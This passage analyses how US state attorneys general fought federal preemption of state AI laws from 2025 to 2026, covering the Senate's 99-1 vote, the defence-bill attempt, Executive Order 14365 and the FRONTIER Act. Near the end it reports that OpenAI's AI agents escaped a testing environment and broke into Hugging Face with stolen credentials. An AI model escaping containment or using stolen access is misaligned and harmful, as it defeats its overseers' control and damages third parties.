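By then the Senate was in a "vote-a-rama", a marathon session in which senators vote on one amendment after another. The Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025) logged Cruz's speech on the moratorium at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July. He said that President Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that "outside interests" had opposed it, including China, Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate use a voice vote, which would not record how each senator voted, to adopt Blackburn's amendment striking the section. Blackburn asked for a roll call.

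Blackburn offered amendment 2814 for herself and Cantwell. The Congressional Record lists three more senators as cosponsors: Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Andy Kim of New Jersey. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The Record prints the vote under 30 June because the session began that day.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. He voted against H.R. 1 as a whole later that day, so loyalty to the bill cannot explain his vote to keep the moratorium.

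The tally makes opposition to the moratorium look much broader than it was, since Cruz himself voted to strike it. By a rough count, if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had voted to strike the provision, the four Republicans who had opposed it from the start would have brought the total to 51, a majority. Without Blackburn the total would have been 50, and a tie defeats an amendment, as happened to a Democratic amendment on school vouchers that same night. Other Republicans may have had private doubts, but the count fits what both sides said. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily". Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said that just hours earlier it had looked as if the moratorium might survive.

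After Blackburn left the deal, the moratorium's supporters expected to lose and had little reason to defend it in a recorded vote. Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on it at all. The vote therefore shows that almost no senator wanted to be on record supporting a losing provision, but it is weaker evidence that 99 senators opposed preemption.

The moratorium still had powerful backers. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) names Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios among them. Brett Guthrie, whose House committee had written the original clause, promised to keep trying. "We're still gonna work it," he said, according to Inside Privacy.

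### What the attorneys general contributed

The joint letter of 40 attorneys general predated both the BEAD condition and the compromise, so it addressed neither. After the text changed, two attorneys general joined their states' senators, Blackburn and Cantwell, at a press briefing on 18 June. They were Skrmetti of Tennessee, who had co-led the May letter, and Nick Brown of Washington, a Democrat. Skrmetti said that the moratorium would put the public "at the mercy of the judgment of Big Tech" for ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). Five days later, six Democratic attorneys general sent Senate leaders a separate letter.

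State legislators from all 50 states also opposed the provision, and MeriTalk reports that more than 260 of them signed a letter to Congress. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes an appeal from parents who had lost children to online harms. One was Megan Garcia, the mother of the 14-year-old Florida boy who died after using a Character.AI chatbot. She wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

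House Republicans had more direct leverage because the House had to approve any changes the Senate made, and it had first passed H.R. 1 by a single vote. *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (Duffy, 2025) reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia warned she would vote against the whole bill if the moratorium stayed in. A few more Republicans taking the same position could have endangered the president's main piece of legislation.

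Blackburn's change of mind settled the outcome, so her explanations are the best evidence of who influenced it. On the Senate floor, she regretted that she and Cruz had not found a compromise that would "protect our Governors, our legislators, State legislators, our attorneys general" and House members who were worried. She therefore had the attorneys general in mind, but as one group among several. Her written statement did not mention them, and said the provision could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives."

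The order of events also counts against giving the attorneys general the main credit. The House passed the moratorium six days after their joint letter. Blackburn appeared with Skrmetti on 18 June but still made a deal with Cruz on 29 June. She abandoned it after a day of criticism of the burden clause. Cantwell's office quoted more than 20 critics of the deal on 30 June, none of them an attorney general. Some attorneys general may have called senators privately, but there is no public evidence of this.

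Axios found that some other Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws, while others disliked the threat to broadband grants. Many people in state government shared these interests with the attorneys general. The May letter had made the case for state laws, but it could not have mentioned the threat to the grants, which did not yet exist. Governors probably had more influence on the grants, because their states stood to lose the money. The 17 governors who wrote were also all Republicans and made up a majority of the party's governors, whereas 15 of the 40 attorneys general were Republicans.

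Cantwell cited the 40 attorneys general in her statement after the vote, along with the governors and groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. She had opposed the moratorium throughout, so her statement shows that she found the attorneys general useful as evidence of bipartisan opposition, but not that they changed any votes.

In a statement published in *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Skrmetti thanked Blackburn for her "unwavering commitment to the role of the states" and claimed no credit for himself or his colleagues. Governor Sanders, by contrast, called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors".

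The attorneys general probably helped most by acting early. Fifteen Republican attorneys general had publicly opposed the clause by 16 May, about six weeks before the Republican governors wrote their letter. That made it easier for a Republican senator to object without appearing to side with the Democrats, although no senator is known to have given this as a reason.

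## The defence bill letters of November 2025 and what followed

House Republican leaders revived preemption less than five months after the Senate had rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that they were seeking support for adding to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) a ban on enforcing state AI laws. Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. The NDAA is not a reconciliation bill, so the Byrd rule did not apply and supporters did not have to present the ban as a condition of federal spending. But the bill needed 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so it needed Democratic votes.

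President Trump endorsed the plan the next evening, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). He warned that China would otherwise catch up, and told Congress to use the defence bill or pass a separate one. A federal standard is different from a bare ban on state enforcement, and it was unclear which one Congress would get. Even in December, Broadband Breakfast could not establish what the text would have been (*Scalise*, 2025). The attorneys general had to argue against a proposal whose wording they had not seen.

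### What was new in the argument

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders on his own on 21 November (California Attorney General, 2025). He wanted any federal AI law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, which he took as evidence that state regulation and innovation can coexist. This is weak evidence about AI laws in particular, because the companies were already there when California's governor signed the state's law on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, that September.

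The joint letter followed on 25 November, led by Republicans John Formella of New Hampshire and Derek Brown of Utah and Democrats Letitia James of New York and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* describes it as a short follow-up to the May letter from 40 attorneys general. Both letters listed many of the same state laws as endangered, including those on deepfakes, spam calls and rent-setting algorithms. The rent example was stronger in November because New York had enacted a ban in October.

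The main addition concerned chatbots. The attorneys general warned of "delusional generative AI outputs" that endanger mental health and of AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways", as quoted by JURIST. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) mentions chatbots that had encouraged suicidal thoughts in children and adults.

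Chatbots gave the attorneys general a stronger case than most of their earlier examples. Hardly any other product holds private, open-ended conversations with children, so a state rule on how a chatbot must respond when a child mentions suicide would be hard to present as a generally applicable law. Under the House moratorium, such a rule would probably have been unenforceable unless it carried a criminal penalty. General liability law would still have covered some of the harm, as the suit against Character.AI had shown. The attorneys general acknowledged this more than they had in May. According to Kelley Drye, they wanted "narrowly tailored" AI laws to "complement longstanding" laws against unfair and deceptive practices. That position is easier to defend than the claim that Americans would be "entirely unprotected".

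Jackson cited a weaker example from his own state, North Carolina's measures against the use of AI in child pornography, revenge porn and sextortion. The final House text in May had exempted criminal penalties, so a new ban on the same model would still have let prosecutors enforce any such law that makes the conduct a crime.

The attorneys general also objected to putting the moratorium in a defence bill. They asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the NDAA, and Bonta wanted legislators to concentrate on national defence and the welfare of service members. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that nobody could argue the ban had anything to do with defence. Trump's warning about China was an argument for such a link, but a weak one, since most of the state laws at issue dealt with matters such as scams, privacy and deepfakes. The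 objection to using the NDAA was procedural and would not have applied to the separate bill that Trump had offered as an alternative.

### Who signed in November

The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) lists 36 signers: 32 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. *AGs Urge Congress To Reject Trump's Ban On State AI Laws* (Riley, 2025) also counts 32 states, but Connecticut's attorney general put the whole coalition at 37, according to *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (MLex, 2025).

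Sources disagree on whether Nebraska or Nevada signed the letter. The National Association of Attorneys General lists Nebraska on its page for the letter, under the postal code NE, but the press release it issued a day later lists Nevada, as does North Carolina's press release. Nevada is the more likely signer, because it had signed in May and Nebraska had not, and a clerk could easily have typed NE instead of NV.

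If Nevada signed, Idaho was the only state to join since May. Six states dropped out: Arkansas, Colorado, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. The number of Republican state attorneys general who signed fell from 15 to 11, and the number of Democrats from 22 to 21.

Idaho's Raúl Labrador, a Republican, explained his signature as a matter of states' rights. In his office's release, *Attorney General Labrador Pushes Back Against Federal Overreach*, he rejected any federal attempt to dictate how a state protects its residents, so long as the state respects the Constitution. His office also counted him among the attorneys general who had opposed the summer's ban, although Idaho had not signed the May letter. North Carolina's release has a nearly identical sentence about Jackson, who had signed that letter, so Idaho may have adapted a shared draft.

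Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, did not sign, but he wrote separately "to emphasize certain points made in their letter", so his absence did not signal support for the moratorium. The other five attorneys general who dropped out, all Republicans, are not known to have given a reason. Trump's endorsement of the moratorium a week earlier may have made signing riskier for Republicans, though 11 still signed.

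### How the provision fell out of the defence bill

On 2 December, Scalise gave up on using the NDAA to preempt state AI laws. He told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that Republicans were "still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The compromise text of the bill, which the House Armed Services Committee released on 7 December, left the ban out.

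The attorneys general's influence is even harder to establish in December than in the summer, because no senator cast a recorded vote or explained a change of mind. Broadband Breakfast attributes the fiercest opposition to Democrats and to several Republican legislators and governors. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had called the proposal "a poison pill" on the day Scalise announced it, and the defence bill could not pass the Senate without Democratic votes. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, written for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie credited state legislators, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Neither list includes attorneys general. Jackson's office had claimed that attorneys general "successfully defeated" the summer proposal, but the order of events does not support giving them that much credit,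 and the evidence for their influence in December is no better.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump turned to executive power as soon as the attempt to put a moratorium in the defence bill failed. On 8 December he promised an order that would create "one rulebook" for AI, StateScoop reported, and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to attach conditions about state AI laws to BEAD broadband money, reviving the method Cruz had used in the Senate.

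An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. Preemption requires an act of Congress or an agency rule authorised by Congress, so attorneys general could keep enforcing their AI laws unless a court stopped them. The order therefore left the states in a better legal position than the moratorium would have. Its financial threat was more immediate, because a state might repeal or soften a law to protect its broadband money without a court ruling. Members of Congress had objected to this threat before Trump signed the order. In a letter of 26 November, Matsui (2025) argued that conditions on BEAD money would "punish communities for insisting on reasonable safeguards".

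The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require an AI model to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a state that makes a developer correct its model for bias may be forcing the developer to deceive customers. The FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026. Such statements set out for companies how an agency interprets the law, but they do not bind courts. The interpretation is bold because state bans on deceptive practices have operated alongside the federal ban for decades, and many states modelled theirs on it.

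MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes how the White House also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that state legislators were still passing more AI laws six months after the order. They had retreated from broad measures, such as holding developers accountable for biased systems, after governors vetoed or derailed several. Instead, they were writing narrower measures about children's chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risks.

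The attorneys general also used the powers they already had. On 9 December 2025, two days before Trump signed the order, 42 of them wrote to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta and nine other companies, demanding that they fix their chatbots' "delusional" and sycophantic outputs. The letter had more signatories than either letter to Congress. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) lists deaths in New Jersey, Florida and California among the incidents behind it.

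### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Supporters of preemption still needed Congress, and *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that they would make no progress there without Democrats. Jay Obernolte, who had defended the House moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to LawAI, he finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who attributed her decision to the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model.

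On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected it to displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Her office also said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the minimum standards in existing state law into a federal maximum.

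Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to undergo assessment by independent organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

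The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and reporting of safety incidents. Section 9, which contains the ban, does not define "new", so a court might have to decide whether California could still enforce a frontier AI law it passed before Congress acted. Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no end date.

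In other respects it is far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, state rules on the use of AI, and laws that protect minors. The word "and" had put general laws at risk in the moratorium, but here it joins separate powers that states would keep. Utah could still require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, because that duty concerns the use of AI, not catastrophic risk. A state could also regulate how chatbots talk to children, the subject the attorneys general had added in November.

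State attorneys general would gain a new power to sue, subject to federal control. Those who opted in would receive the independent assessments of the largest developers and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. They would normally have to notify the US Attorney General before suing. While a suit by the US Attorney General was pending, no state could sue the same company over the same violation. If the state had sued first, a federal suit would stop the state's case, which could resume only if the court dismissed the federal claim without deciding it. An administration could therefore halt a state suit it opposed by filing its own.

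The sponsors presented the bill as a replacement for varying state rules. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action as of early September.

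### The letter of 26 attorneys general, September 2026

On 24 September 2026, 26 attorneys general went beyond asking Congress to leave state law alone and called for immediate federal regulation of AI development. The immediate cause was an attack that Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, had reported on 16 July. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged dangerous and unlawful actions by their own agents.

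Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) sets out the coalition's demands:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts;
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings;
- safety decisions by experienced people free of pressure to maximise profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
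- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce federal ones.

Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican state attorney general to sign, though the coalition described itself as bipartisan. Virginia's signer was a Democrat who had succeeded Jason Miyares in January. The table counts Nevada, not Nebraska, as a signer in November 2025.

| Letter to Congress | Democratic states | Republican states | DC and territories | Total |
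|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 22 | 15 | 3 | 40 |
| November 2025 | 21 | 11 | 4 | 36 |
| September 2026 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 26 |

None of the 11 Republicans who had signed in November signed in September, not even Formella and Brown, who had led the earlier letter. This does not show that they had come to favour preemption. The first two letters asked Congress only not to block state AI laws, while the third asked it to regulate the AI industry and slow it down through international agreements. A Republican who opposed the moratorium on grounds of states' rights, as Labrador did, could consistently refuse to sign the third letter.

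The FRONTIER Act would partly meet the first two demands, since it provides for outside assessment and incident reporting, but it conflicts with the fifth. It would preempt state law on incident reporting, which the Hugging Face attack had made urgent, and its rules on pending federal suits fall short of "full authority" for the states. Colorado signed the September letter, although Weiser had told Congress ten months earlier that he would accept broad preemption in return for federal standards that states could enforce. That position is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the letter. Trahan moved closer to the letter's position in November 2026, when she proposed floor preemption, which would let states keep stronger rules.

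### The suits against OpenAI as a test

The signers of the September letter also told Congress they were "working to hold frontier AI labs accountable under existing state laws", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). Three weeks later, on 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, although its attorney general had signed none of the three letters to Congress.

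A state's general ban on deceptive practices ordinarily covers allegations that a company misdescribed its product. The 2025 House moratorium would probably not have blocked such a claim against OpenAI, because the state would be treating it like any other company, such as a carmaker that lied about its brakes. OpenAI could have raised the same objections as the seller of the financial advice chatbot, but they would probably have delayed the case rather than ended it.

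The moratorium would have mattered more to the remedy. OpenAI would have had a much stronger case against an order to change how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager than against a penalty for false advertising, because the order would impose a requirement on the design of an AI system, while the penalty would leave the product as it is. Any claim under a civil statute written specifically for chatbots would almost certainly have failed.

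The FRONTIER Act would create few of these difficulties. Section 9 covers only disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, and it expressly leaves general laws and protections for minors to the states.
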